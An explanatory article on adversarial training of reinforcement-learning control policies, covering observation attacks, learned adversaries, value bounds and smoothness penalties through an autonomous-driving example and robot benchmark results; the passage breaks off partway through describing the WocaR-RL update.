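# Value bounds and smoothness penalties in adversarial training of reinforcement-learning policies

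## Policies, critics and attacks on observations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards for their results. The rule it learns, called the policy, chooses actions based on measurements of the world. These can be wrong because sensors have noise and an attacker may tamper with the data. Small, carefully chosen errors can make a well-trained policy fail. In adversarial training, a widely used defence, an adversary distorts the measurements during training so that the policy learns to act well on distorted measurements too. This has side effects, and researchers have added constraints to limit them, two of which are covered here. A value bound limits how much harm a learned estimate predicts an adversary could do. A smoothness penalty keeps the policy's action on a distorted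 measurement close to its action on the true one.

The running example is a car that approaches a junction and must cross the path of oncoming traffic. At each step it receives the measured positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and chooses an acceleration. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained such a car in a traffic simulator. Its observation is its own speed and heading, plus the distance, direction and speed of the six nearest vehicles. Its action is a single acceleration between −7.6 and +7.6 m/s².

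### Policy, return and critic

A policy, written π, maps an observation o to an action. It may be deterministic, so that π(o) is a single acceleration such as −5 m/s², or it may give a probability density π(a|o) over possible accelerations, as *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (2025) does. The state is everything true of the road, including a cyclist hidden behind a lorry, while the observation is only the sensors' output. Many texts use one letter for both; Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses s for "a state or observation". This is harmless unless an attack changes the observation but not the state.

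The reward at each step scores what has just happened. In the system of Fan and colleagues it is the car's speed divided by the maximum speed of 15 m/s, minus 1 if there is a collision. Training aims at the return, the sum of rewards from now on, in which each later reward counts for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The factor also sets the policy's effective horizon. For a car that chooses an action every 0.1 seconds, γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of about two seconds, and a collision three seconds away carries only about a fifth of its full weight.

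Nobody can compute the return in advance, so many methods learn a critic, a function Q(o, a) that estimates the future return from taking action a on observation o and following the policy afterwards. Training compares each estimate with the reward and the next estimate that follow it. Suppose the critic gives an action a value of 22. The car takes the action, earns a reward of 0.8, and arrives at an observation where the critic predicts 20. The better-informed estimate is 0.8 + 0.99 × 20 = 20.6, so the first estimate was 1.4 too high, and training adjusts the critic to reduce the square of that error.

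An actor-critic method trains a policy (the actor) and a critic side by side, and improves the policy by following the critic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) gives the update for deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard method for continuous actions. In the notation used here, with φ for the policy's parameters and J for its expected return, it reads:

∇_φ J ≈ E[ ∇_a Q(o, a) · ∇_φ π(o) ], with the first gradient taken at a = π(o)

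The first factor is the direction in which a small change in the action would raise the critic's estimate. The second is how the action changes with each policy parameter. If braking a little harder would raise the critic's estimate, the update changes the parameters so that the car brakes a little harder on observations like this one.

Errors in the critic therefore lead to errors in the policy. DDPG tends to overestimate values, so Fan and colleagues train two critics and use the lower estimate. The critic in proximal policy optimization (PPO), another common method, estimates the value of a situation, V(o), without taking an action as input. PPO makes actions more likely if they turned out better than that estimate, and limits how much one update can change the policy. Because V(o) does not depend on the action, it cannot be used to rank braking against accelerating, and any technique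 that needs such a ranking has to train a separate Q.

### Attacks on observations

In an observation attack the adversary adds a perturbation δ to what the policy receives:

o′ = o + δ, where no coordinate of δ is larger than ε in absolute value

The policy then chooses a = π(o′), and that action takes effect in the true state. The number ε is the perturbation budget. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formalized this setting as a "state-adversarial" decision process. They give the example of a car that plans its route from a GPS position and hits a wall because the position is slightly off. The error need not come from an attacker, and a policy that performs well under the worst perturbation within ε also performs well under any sensor error of that size. Other research on robust reinforcement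 learning lets an opponent push the robot or change its mass or the friction of the floor, which changes the environment itself rather than the policy's observations.

The budget ε usually applies to each coordinate separately, so an adversary can shift the distance, direction and speed of all six vehicles at once, each by the full ε. The budget's unit depends on how the designer scaled the observation, so a budget of 0.05 in one task is hard to compare with 0.05 in another.

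A hypothetical driving policy shows how a small observation error can be dangerous. Let x be the oncoming vehicle's distance from the crossing point in units of 100 m, and let the policy set the car's acceleration to a = 220x − 71, clipped to ±7.6 m/s². The slope is steep because the policy has to switch between waiting and going at some distance. When the oncoming vehicle is 30 m away, x = 0.30 and a = −5, so the car brakes. An adversary with a budget of 0.01 can make the distance read 31 m, and the car still brakes, at −2.8. With a budget of 0.03, the adversary can make it read 33 m, and the car accelerates gently, at +1.6. With a budget of 0.05, the adversary can make it read 35 m, and the car accelerates at +6.

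Now suppose the car decides once a second. It is travelling at 8 m/s, 20 m short of the crossing point, and the other vehicle, approaching at 15 m/s, will get there in two seconds. On the true reading, the car brakes and stops after about 6 m. On the false one, it accelerates for a second, covering 11 m and reaching 14 m/s. By then the other vehicle is so close that no error within the budget can hide it, and the policy brakes with full force. But stopping from 14 m/s takes about 13 m and only 9 m are left, so the single false reading a second earlier puts the car on the crossing point just before the other vehicle arrives.

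### One-step and learned adversaries

The simplest adversaries attack each time step independently. The maximal action difference attack of Zhang and colleagues searches within the budget for the δ that moves the action furthest from π(o). In the example, it would choose the +5 m error, which changes the acceleration by 11 m/s², over the −5 m error, which changes it by only 2.6 m/s² before the car reaches its braking limit. Here the largest change happens to be the dangerous one. If the oncoming vehicle were at 34 m, where the policy accelerates at +3.8 m/s², the largest change would come from a reading of 29 m, which would make the car brake at −7.2 m/s². The car would only lose time, unless another vehicle were close behind.

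A critic can direct the attack better. The adversary looks for the perturbation δ that minimises Q(o, π(o + δ)), the critic's estimate of the return from the action the policy takes when it observes o + δ. The first argument must be the true observation o, because the action takes effect in the true state. An earlier formulation used the perturbed observation for both, and Zhang and colleagues found the corrected version more successful. The attack still depends on the critic's accuracy and chooses each perturbation separately.

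Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, start from the fact that once the policy is frozen, the policy and the road together form one environment for the adversary. The adversary's action is the perturbation, clipped to the budget, and its reward is the negative of the policy's reward. Any reinforcement-learning method can train the adversary, which needs no access to the policy's internals. Because it maximises return over many steps, it can plan ahead, choosing a perturbation that has no immediate benefit but leads to a crash later.

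They compared attacks on PPO policies for four simulated robots, trained without any defence. The figures are average rewards over 50 episodes:

| Robot | Budget ε | No attack | Random noise | Maximal action difference | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3167 | 2101 | 1410 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4472 | 3007 | 2869 | 1086 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5687 | 5261 | 1759 | −872 |
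| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7117 | 5486 | 1836 | −660 |

The negative rewards mean that the robot ran the wrong way. The margin may be partly due to tuning, since the researchers tried many settings for the learned adversary and reported the most damaging. Even so, the gap on Ant and HalfCheetah is a different kind of failure, and a policy that has faced only random noise or one-step attacks has not faced the strongest attack the budget allows.

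The adversary's reward matters as much as its planning horizon. With the driving reward above, a collision loses the car 1 point plus whatever it would have earned afterwards. Holding a car that would otherwise drive at 12 m/s at a standstill for ten steps loses it 8 points. An adversary that only minimises the car's reward may well cause traffic jams rather than collisions. Fan and colleagues therefore reward their adversary only for collisions. It works in two stages. A learned network picks a target acceleration for the car, and a gradient search of 50 small steps then finds a δ within the budget that brings π(o + δ) as close to that target as it can. This search does need the policy's gradients.

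### The training loop and the constrained problem

Adversarial training puts such an adversary inside the training process. In the alternating version of Zhang and colleagues from 2021, each round has two halves:

1. Hold the adversary fixed. Run the policy on distorted observations, record the distorted observations, actions and rewards, and update the policy.
2. Hold the policy fixed. Run the adversary against it, record the true observations, perturbations and reversed rewards, and update the adversary.

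The researchers got worse results when they used the true observation, which is available in the simulator, to update the policy and its critic than when they hid it from the policy's updates. They also found that policies with a memory of earlier observations tended to be more robust. This makes sense for driving, because if an oncoming vehicle seems to have moved backwards since the last reading, the new reading is probably false.

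Nothing in this loop protects behaviour on clean observations. Training can become unstable, and the policy may, as *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) warns, adapt to the particular attacker it trains against. The remedy studied here keeps the loop and restricts the policies it may arrive at. In general form, the problem is to find the policy π that maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ], where aₜ = π(oₜ + δₜ)

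subject to two constraints:

E[ Q_adv(o, π(o)) ] ≤ d₁ (the value bound)

E[ ‖π(o) − π(o′)‖² ] ≤ d₂ (the smoothness constraint)

Here Q_adv is a critic that estimates the future harm from an action, such as discounted collisions, so low values are good. The three lines use different observations. The return is measured with the policy acting on distorted observations, the value bound applies only to the action on the clean observation, and the smoothness constraint compares the policy's behavior on the clean and distorted observations. During training, each constraint is usually added as a penalty, either with a fixed weight or with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that rises while the constrained average is above its threshold and falls while it is below.

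Both constraints apply to averages, so they can be met despite a rare but severe failure. The jump from −5 to +6 m/s² in the example is a squared distance of 121. If it happened once in 12,100 observations and the actions agreed everywhere else, the average would be 0.01, the value Fan and colleagues chose for both thresholds.

They write the thresholds d₁ and d₂ as ε₁ and ε₂, as papers in this field often do, so readers can mistake them for perturbation budgets. A perturbation budget ε limits how far the adversary may move a measurement, whereas d₁ limits an estimate of future harm and d₂ limits a squared distance between actions. The driving experiments use 0.01 for both thresholds and for the smallest of three budgets, so the value alone does not show which is meant. Papers that train with PPO may also use ε for the limit on how far one update may change the probability of an action.

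## What goes wrong when adversarial training is unconstrained

Adversarial training scores a policy only by its return under the current adversary. That return can rise while the policy gets worse in other respects. The policy may overfit to that adversary, its behaviour on clean observations may drift, or learning may become unstable and fail. Telling these failures apart requires also logging the return on clean observations, the return under a fresh adversary trained against a frozen copy of the policy, and the critic's predictions alongside the returns the policy then earned.

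### Three failures and their signs

Suppose the adversary in the driving example always adds 5 m to the oncoming vehicle's distance. The policy can learn to subtract 5 m from every reading and drive as well as before against this adversary. With true readings, the original policy sets off when the other vehicle is more than about 32 m away. If a different adversary subtracts 5 m from the distance, the retrained policy waits until the gap is about 42 m. When a policy fits one adversary like this, its return under that adversary keeps rising during training, while its return under a new adversary stalls or falls. Adversarially trained image classifiers showed a similar pattern earlier, when their accuracy on attacked test images fell while their accuracy on attacked training images still rose.

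A policy can overfit to attack strength alone. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) trained policies for the simulated robot HalfCheetah against attacks of one fixed strength. Each policy did well against attacks of that strength but much less well against considerably weaker or stronger ones.

The retrained car's policy has also drifted. On a clean reading of 34 m, it brakes at −7.2 m/s², whereas the original policy accelerated at +3.8 m/s². Drift appears in the log as a falling clean return, but the designer can detect it earlier and more directly by saving a set of clean observations and measuring how far the policy's actions on them have changed since training began. Some drift is reasonable, since a car that may misread a distance by 5 m should leave a larger gap. Drift becomes a failure when the clean return falls and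 the return under fresh attacks does not improve.

Instability has two main causes. The first is that each update of the adversary makes experience recorded against its earlier versions less relevant, so the policy is always training on slightly outdated data and its return may swing up and down. The second is that the adversary may be so strong that no policy can earn much reward against it. The policy then has little to learn from, and both the clean and the attacked return stay near the minimum or collapse as the perturbation budget grows. Often, among runs that differ only in their random seed, some succeed and others fail. Another warning sign is that the critic's predictions fall further and further below the returns the policy actually earns.

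### How often the adversary acts

In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of changing how often the adversary acts during data collection. Their method, VALT, is a robust version of soft actor-critic (SAC), an actor-critic method that rewards the policy for keeping its actions somewhat random. SAC is off-policy, meaning that it stores past experience in a buffer and keeps learning from it after the policy has changed. VALT uses an adversary when the policy collects experience, when the critic learns, and when the policy learns from the critic. The experiment changed only the first of these uses, with the adversary perturbing none, half, or all of the collected experience.

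Policies for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner with 17 measurements, were trained for 1 million steps, and those for Ant, a four-legged robot with 111 measurements, for 3 million. The budget was 0.15 for both. For each setting, the researchers trained eight policies with different random seeds, took the one with the median result, and ran it for 20 episodes without an attack and under each of eight attacks. The last column of the table gives the average return under the most damaging attack.

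| Robot | Experience collected under attack | Smoothness penalty | Clean return | Lowest attacked return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Plain SAC, no defence | No | 10,985 | −51 |
| HalfCheetah | 0% | No | 9,083 | 1,290 |
| HalfCheetah | 50% | No | 7,782 | 2,660 |
| HalfCheetah | 100% | No | 6,100 | 3,329 |
| HalfCheetah | 100% | Yes | 5,881 | 3,584 |
| Ant | Plain SAC, no defence | No | 6,583 | −1,953 |
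| Ant | 0% | Yes | 6,062 | 40 |
| Ant | 50% | Yes | 6,719 | 2,757 |
| Ant | 100% | Yes | 6,069 | 2,908 |
| Ant | 100%, adversary strengthened gradually | Yes | 6,420 | 3,022 |

On HalfCheetah, more frequent attacks made the policy more robust but reduced its clean return. At an attack rate of 100%, its clean return was 44% lower than plain SAC's. The researchers suggest that at 0% the buffer holds only favourable situations, so the critic and the policy are trained only on attacks one step away from a stable gait and never learn what to do after several successful attacks in a row.

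The lowest return across the attacks doesn't show that the policies ranked differently against different attackers. Two of the eight attacks were learned adversaries of the same design, one trained with SAC and the other with PPO. Against the SAC adversary, the 50% policy did best of the three trained without the penalty, earning 5,644 compared with 3,329 for the 100% policy. Against the PPO adversary, it did worst, earning 2,660, less than even the 0% policy's 3,332. Which rate looks best could therefore depend on which of these adversaries a designer tests with.

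On Ant, by contrast, the policy trained without attacks during data collection walked well on clean observations but failed almost completely under attack, despite the smoothness penalty. Results hardly differed between attack rates of 50% and 100%, given that returns varied by well over 1,000 from one episode to the next. According to the paper's main text, a rate of 100% corrupts training on Ant because the policy becomes too pessimistic. The evidence is thin, because three of eight seeds got stuck in a poor solution at that rate, compared with the usual two. When the researchers began with a nearly random adversary and strengthened it over the first 2.7 million steps, learning was stable in all eight seeds.

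The clearest collapse came when Nakanishi and colleagues removed the adversary from the policy's updates on Ant but left it in the critic's, without a smoothness penalty. The clean return fell from 6,251 to 3 in one version of VALT and from 3,293 to 993 in the other. Removing the adversary from the critic's updates instead caused no collapse. A likely reason is that the critic predicted returns under attacks that the policy had never trained against. Its predictions kept falling, and the policy learned from them. The researchers saw a similar collapse on all four of their robots when they adapted WocaR, an existing method with a separate worst-case critic, to SAC. Training went well at first but broke down as the attack budget increased. A pessimistic critic is therefore risky unless the policy trains against the same attacks that the critic assumes.

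### Limiting the adversary

One response to these failures is to restrict the adversary rather than the policy, for example by limiting when it attacks. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue that an adversary which attacks at every step is easy to recognise, because all the robot's observations shift at once. The robot then learns to move cautiously all the time, and its real weaknesses remain. Their adversary receives a fixed penalty for each step it attacks, so it reserves its attacks for moments when the robot is close to falling. They also give it a separate reward for making the robot fall because, they argue, an adversary rewarded only with the negative of the robot's reward may stop improving, and the robot then overfits to a weak opponent.

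The restriction can also apply to the kind of error. An ordinary budget takes no account of how likely each error is in practice. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024), in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*, start from a prior p(o′|o), an assumed distribution of the noise that the sensors produce. The adversary chooses its own distribution ν(o′|o) over perturbed observations to minimise

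E[ Q(o, π(o′)) ] + τ · D(ν ‖ p), with o′ drawn from ν

Here D is a divergence, a measure of how far ν departs from the prior, and τ is a temperature that sets the price of departing from it. The adversary can use only perturbations to which the prior gives some probability. If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard choice, the best attack has an exact formula:

ν(o′|o) = p(o′|o) · exp( −Q(o, π(o′)) / τ ) / Z

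Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The attack reweights the ordinary noise so that errors leading to lower returns become more likely. Lowering the temperature τ moves the adversary from ordinary noise to the worst case. Suppose the oncoming vehicle is 30 m away, the prior gives equal probability to readings of 25, 30 and 35 m, and the critic predicts returns of 9, 10 and 4 for the resulting actions. At τ = 100, the dangerous reading of 35 m has a probability of 35%, barely above its prior of one third. Its probability rises to 88% at τ = 2 and to more than 99.9% at τ = 0.5.

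The temperature τ has the same unit as the return, so if all rewards double, τ must also double to keep the attack the same. The 2025 experiments used values between 2 and 8, with discounted returns of roughly 300 to 500. The prior can be a bell curve fitted to a real sensor's errors. A uniform prior within ±ε restores the usual budget, but the attack uses damaging errors more often instead of always using the worst one.

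The 2024 paper turns this into two practical attacks. The soft worst attack (SofA) draws candidate errors from the prior and picks one, favouring those with low predicted returns. The epsilon worst attack (EpsA) comes from a different divergence. With a set probability, it applies the worst error a gradient search finds within the budget, and otherwise it draws an error at random.

VALT trains with these two adversaries and avoids the separate simulator runs that alternating training needs for the adversary. The VALT adversary minimises the same critic that the policy maximises, so one critic serves both, and the stored experience is enough. With the exact formula above, and leaving out SAC's bonus for randomness, the critic's learning target is the reward plus the discounted value of

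−τ · log E[ exp( −Q(o, π(o′)) / τ ) ], with o′ drawn from the prior p

where o is now the next observation. This is a soft minimum. In the example with τ = 2 it equals 5.9, between the plain average of 7.7 and the worst case of 4.

On HalfCheetah, the EpsA version of VALT, with a smoothness penalty, kept a return of 4,647 under its most damaging attack after 1 million simulator steps. An alternating method built on PPO kept 3,504 after 10 million steps, and another that paired a SAC policy with a PPO adversary kept 1,823 after 6 million. Nakanishi and colleagues suspect that alternating training struggles because the designer has to balance the learning speeds of the policy and the adversary. VALT used fewer simulator steps than the alternating methods, but its training still took more than twice as long as plain SAC.

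An adversary with a temperature resembles what game theorists call a player with bounded rationality, who usually picks a good move but sometimes errs. *Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Alvarez, Reddi and D'Eramo, 2025) used such an adversary to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk around a moving obstacle. The adversary was the obstacle itself, so it did not attack the robot's observations. It moved almost at random at first, and its temperature was lowered in small steps, only while the robot's average return stayed above a threshold. The temperature therefore stopped falling when the robot struggled, unlike in VALT's gradual version, which follows a fixed schedule.

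In new mazes with extra obstacles, the robot scored 0.39 on the paper's robustness measure, compared with 0.13 for a robot trained with an adversary but without this schedule. Robots trained with a still or randomly moving obstacle scored 0. The paper prints these scores with a per cent sign, but they look more like fractions, so only the comparison between them is safe to use.

### Attacks that leave a share of the reward

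A temperature or a budget is the same in every state, but errors do more damage in some states than in others. Schott and colleagues illustrate this with a narrow bridge. An agent on open ground can recover even when an adversary hides most of its observation, but the same attack on the bridge makes it fall, however long it has trained. Attacks near the bridge are useful if there is another way across, because they teach the agent to take the safer route. If the bridge is the only way, attacks on it have to stay weak, or the agent never learns to cross.

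Their reward-preserving attacks limit the adversary by the reward that remains within reach. Let Q_clean be the best return available from a situation without attacks, and Q_worst the best return available under the strongest attack. An attack is α-reward-preserving if a policy adapted to it can still achieve at least

Q_worst + α (Q_clean − Q_worst)

With a clean value of 100, a worst-case value of 20 and α = 0.6, the attack must leave a value of at least 68 achievable. This minimum rises from 20 at α = 0, where the attack can do its maximum damage, to 100 at α = 1, where it can do none.

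The researchers compared this rule with a standard method that plans for the worst case, using a small grid world with deadly cells where the adversary altered the agent's movements. The standard method made the agent so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal. With the rule set to α = 0.3, the agent reached the goal.

For a neural-network policy nobody knows the best achievable returns, so Schott and colleagues estimate them from a copy of the policy that lags slightly behind it. The attack therefore leaves the required share of the return only approximately. The method computes the direction of the attack from a gradient through the critic and the policy. To limit the attack's strength, it uses a second kind of critic that takes the strength as an input and predicts the return for each of 40 candidates. The limit is the largest candidate that leaves the required share. The method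 then draws the actual strength at random from a distribution that falls below the limit 99% of the time and averages about a fifth of it.

The tests used HalfCheetah with three seeds. A SAC policy trained for 20 million steps without attacks and then for another 30 million with them. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 gave strong returns across the whole range of test strengths, and 0.6 gave the best. In the main comparison, the policy trained with α = 0.6 beat those trained with randomly varying attack strengths, both under attack and on clean observations. With other attack methods, a policy trained for one particular strength sometimes did slightly better at that strength but worse at others. All the attacks were random or single gradient steps, so the results don't show how the policies would fare against a learned adversary that plans ahead.

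α also determines whether the agent learns to avoid danger. Suppose the bridge is worth 100 without attacks and 20 under the worst attack, and a detour is worth 90 and 60. With α = 0.6, the bridge is worth about 68 under the attack used in training and the detour 78, so the agent learns to take the detour. With α = 0.9, the values are 92 and 87, so it learns to take the bridge. In general, the agent learns the safer option if that option's advantage under the worst attack is more than about α/(1 − α) times its disadvantage without attacks.

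If the adversary's maximum strength is too great, the agent has no reason to choose a safer route, though it may still learn to recover from individual errors. When an attack can reduce the value of both routes to zero, the bridge scores 60 and the detour 54 at α = 0.6, and the bridge scores higher at every α above zero. The designer therefore still has to choose a sensible maximum strength.

### When a limited adversary is enough

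The researchers trained the SofA version of VALT with and without a smoothness penalty on the policy, which shows how well training against a limited adversary works without the penalty.

| Robot | Budget ε | Clean return, without → with penalty | Lowest attacked return, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 5,604 → 5,655 | 4,981 → 2,838 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,310 → 3,228 | 650 → 2,986 |
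| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 6,100 → 5,881 | 3,329 → 3,584 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 3,293 → 6,719 | 74 → 2,757 |

On Walker2d, training against the limited adversary was enough without the smoothness penalty. The policy kept a return of 4,981 under the most damaging attack, compared with 337 for plain SAC, and lost little on clean observations. Adding the penalty made the result worse. On HalfCheetah, the penalty changed little. A designer could reasonably leave the policy unconstrained in both cases, though each figure comes from a single trained policy.

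Without the smoothness penalty, the Ant policy did not walk well even on clean observations. The adversary on Ant learns from the policy's response how to perturb 111 measurements, and Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that it cannot train properly either if that response is erratic. On Hopper, the policy trained without the penalty earned more than 3,200 under seven of the eight attacks but only 650 under the other. Plain SAC, which has no defense, never fell below 2,979 on Hopper, so adversarial training with a limited adversary had introduced a weakness.

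Limiting the adversary is also a poor substitute for a constraint when the designer cares about a particular kind of harm. Reward-preserving attacks protect a share of the return, and in the driving example most of the return comes from speed. A car could keep 60% of its attainable return and still crash at the end of the trip. Neither a temperature nor a reward share limits expected collisions or how much a false reading can change the car's acceleration. The driving system of Fan and colleagues sets thresholds for both when training the policy. Limits on the adversary apply only during training, and a real attacker can use the whole budget at the worst possible moment.

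## Bounding the value an adversary can expect

A value bound restricts the policy rather than the adversary. The constraint introduced at the start keeps an estimate of future collisions low, but researchers also bound two other quantities with similar names, each from a different critic. A high value is good for one of them, so a designer who confuses the quantities could train the policy in the wrong direction.

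### Collisions, changes in value and the worst return

Fan and colleagues bound the collisions that their adversary can expect. The adversary has two critics of its own, Q_adv,1 and Q_adv,2, which learn from its reward of 1 for each collision. The constraint takes the lower of their estimates for the action the car chooses on a clean observation:

E[ min( Q_adv,1(o, π(o)), Q_adv,2(o, π(o)) ) ] ≤ d₁

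The bound is meant to limit drift in clean driving. It penalises the car for accelerating when a true reading shows a vehicle approaching. Taking the lower of two estimates guards against overestimated returns, but in a limit on harm it can let dangerous actions through, so using the higher estimate would be more cautious. If the critics predict 0.004 and 0.05 collisions, for example, the constraint uses 0.004 and allows the action.

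He, Lou and colleagues, in *Robust decision making for autonomous vehicles at highway on-ramps*, limit how far an attack can change the agent's own value estimate. Their car has to merge onto a highway while facing two kinds of disturbance. A learned adversary disturbs the environment, and a separate attack, which has access to the policy's internals, distorts the observation so as to change the policy's output as much as possible. Training keeps the resulting changes in both the policy and its action-value function within bounds. For a single observation, a bound on the change in value has the form

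| Q(o, π(o)) − Q(o, π(o′)) | ≤ d

where Q is the car's own critic, which predicts its return, and d is the largest change allowed. He and colleagues tested their method in mixed traffic of three densities and report that it was effective compared with competing methods.

A bound like this allows the action to change where the change does little harm. On an empty road, a false reading that makes the car brake slightly does almost no harm, while the same change of acceleration at a junction may be serious. But the bound covers only one step at a time. Nakanishi and colleagues point out that a critic that assumes no later attacks captures only the immediate effect of a perturbation. If the critic is accurate and the bound holds at every observation, attacks at every step can together reduce the expected return by at most d/(1 − γ), which is 100d when γ = 0.99.

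*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the policy's lowest possible return. Its method, WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), trains an extra critic, Q_low(o, a), to predict the return if the policy takes action a now and the strongest adversary within the budget distorts every later observation. The policy learns to choose actions with a higher Q_low, with no threshold to meet. "Bound" here means a lower bound, a level below which the return should not fall.

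A policy that loses little value under attack can still earn less under attack than one that loses more. Suppose a cautious policy earns 10 on clean observations and 9 under the strongest attack, while a fast one earns 15 and 12. The cautious policy meets a limit of 1 on the total loss and the fast one does not, even though the fast one earns more under attack. Training that raises the worst return would favor the fast one. Neither approach limits collisions directly, because both measure return.

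### A choice between four accelerations

The collision bound is the only one of the three that directly rules out actions. Suppose the car has a clean observation and four candidate accelerations. Its own critic predicts returns that already include a penalty for collisions, and the adversary's critic predicts the collisions themselves.

| Acceleration (m/s²) | Predicted return | Predicted collisions |
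|---|---|---|
| −5 | 14.0 | 0.002 |
| −2 | 14.6 | 0.008 |
| +1 | 15.0 | 0.03 |
| +6 | 15.3 | 0.08 |

Without a bound, the car chooses +6. Setting d₁ = 0.05 rules out +6, so the car chooses +1. Setting d₁ = 0.01 also rules out +1, so it chooses −2. With d₁ = 0.001, no action satisfies the bound, and the constrained problem has no solution.

Now suppose the table gives the true values and the adversary's critic is wrong. If the critic underestimates the risk of +1 by 0.025, that action appears to cause 0.005 collisions. At d₁ = 0.01 the car then chooses +1, whose true risk is three times the threshold. If the critic overestimates every risk by 0.005, the car has to give up −2 and brake at −5, and it unnecessarily loses 0.6 of return. If the critic overestimates every risk by 0.01, no action meets the threshold. A threshold of 0.01 is therefore useful only if the critic's errors are clearly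 smaller than 0.01.

In training, the bound applies to an average over many observations, so no single action is strictly forbidden. The policy update maximises the predicted return minus λ times the predicted collisions. With λ = 50, the car in the example chooses −2. If the critic overestimates all four risks equally, this choice doesn't change directly, but the predicted average rises, which increases λ. An error on one action can change the choice directly. For example, if the critic predicts 0.005 collisions for +1, the car chooses +1.

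### Judging the car's actions with the adversary's critic

The adversary's critic learned from the target accelerations that the adversary picks before searching for a perturbation, and from whether a collision followed, not from the car's choices. So Q_adv(o, +6) is the expected discounted number of collisions when the adversary aims for +6, whatever the car then does. Fan and colleagues use the same function to evaluate the car's clean action.

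This substitution makes sense at the current policy's clean action, π(o). If the adversary's target is π(o), it needs no perturbation and the car takes exactly that action, so the critic's estimate is the expected harm if the adversary leaves this step alone and attacks from the next one. The difficulty is with other actions, which matter because the policy update uses the critic to judge whether a different acceleration would be safer.

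The driving policy from the earlier example, a = 220x − 71, shows the problem. When the oncoming vehicle is 30 m away, the car brakes at −5 m/s². With a budget of 0.05, an adversary can produce anything from full braking to +6, so the car mostly takes the actions the adversary targets. A budget of 0.01 limits it to between −7.2 and −2.8. When it aims for +6, the car brakes at −2.8 and doesn't collide, so the critic learns that +6 is about as safe as −2.8. If the policy later drifts towards accelerating on this observation, the bound may not penalise it.

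A smoothness constraint makes this worse because it gives the adversary's target less and less influence on what the car does. In the extreme case, every target leads to the same action, the critic gives every target the same value, and the value bound can't indicate which action is safer. This follows from how the two constraints interact, though how far it happens in practice is an open question. New experience can correct the critic once the policy's clean action has changed, but old experience still affects it. Fan and colleagues trained for 3,000 episodes of at most 30 steps with a buffer that holds a million steps, so the buffer could hold every step of training.

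The critic also has little data on the actions for which the bound depends on its estimates. The adversary's objective is to cause collisions, so it tends to aim for dangerous accelerations and rarely for the safe braking that a good driving policy chooses. The critic therefore has to extrapolate when it estimates the value of safe braking. Training a policy to lower a learned estimate also tends to lead it to actions whose harm the critic underestimates, and taking the lower of two critics' estimates makes the underestimation worse.

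The adversary trains with SAC, which adds a bonus for random choices, called the entropy bonus. By the published equations, the adversary's critic includes this bonus for all later steps. The bonus has a weight of 0.1, while the threshold d₁ is 0.01. If accelerations are scaled to run from −1 to 1 and the adversary picks its targets uniformly at random, the bonus is about 0.07 per step, or 1.7 over the rest of a 30-step episode. That total is 170 times the threshold, even if the car never crashes. If the adversary nearly always picks almost the same target, the entropy is negative, which is possible for continuous actions, and the critic's estimate may fall below zero even when a collision is certain.

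The bonus doesn't necessarily change which action looks safest, because most of it comes from later steps and is similar for every action. But it makes the threshold hard to interpret. If the bonus pushes the estimate above 0.01, the constraint counts as violated however safely the car drives, and the penalty keeps growing. The penalty disappears if the bonus pushes the estimate below 0.01.

Even without the bonus, 0.01 would be a strange limit. The bound is meant to protect driving on clean observations, but the critic's estimate is for a continuing attack, so it depends mostly on how the car performs under attack. The trained car had no collisions on clean observations but crashed in about 13% of episodes under attack with a budget of 0.05. An accurate critic would therefore predict about 0.1 discounted collisions at the start of an attacked episode, ten times the limit.

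Using the adversary's critic is reasonable when the budget lets the adversary reach most of its targets and its experience includes plenty of ordinary driving actions. The designer should also leave the entropy bonus out of the estimate or account for it when setting d₁. Fan and colleagues illustrate the effect of the bound alone with one left-turn scene. Without the bound, the car accelerates at 7 m/s² on a clean observation and crashes, whereas with it the car brakes at −5 m/s².

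A separate collision critic would avoid most of these problems. The simulator records the acceleration the car actually took, so the critic can learn from the same stored experience without extra driving. Its learning target is 1 if a collision has just happened and 0 otherwise, plus the discounted next-step estimate, with no entropy bonus. If the next-step estimate assumes a clean observation, the critic predicts collisions in clean driving, which is the risk the bound should limit. A designer could train two such critics and use the higher estimate.

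### The worst-attack update in WocaR-RL

WocaR-RL avoids the mismatch between targets and actions because its critic learns from the actions the policy takes. Liang and colleagues motivate the method with the example of an agent walking home past rocks and a bomb. Two routes are equally good when nobody attacks, but one passes close to the bomb. A smoothness penalty can keep the agent's actions almost unchanged under attack, but on this route a very small deviation is enough to reach the bomb. To learn to take the other route, the agent needs an estimate of what later attacks could do.

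The learning rule, which they call the worst-attack Bellman operator, is

Q_low(o, a) ← r + γ · min Q_low(o_next, a′), with the minimum over all a′ in A(o_next)

A(o) is the set of actions π(o + δ) that the adversary can produce with perturbations δ within the budget. One update has four steps:

1. Take a stored step of experience, consisting of an observation, an action, a reward and the next observation.
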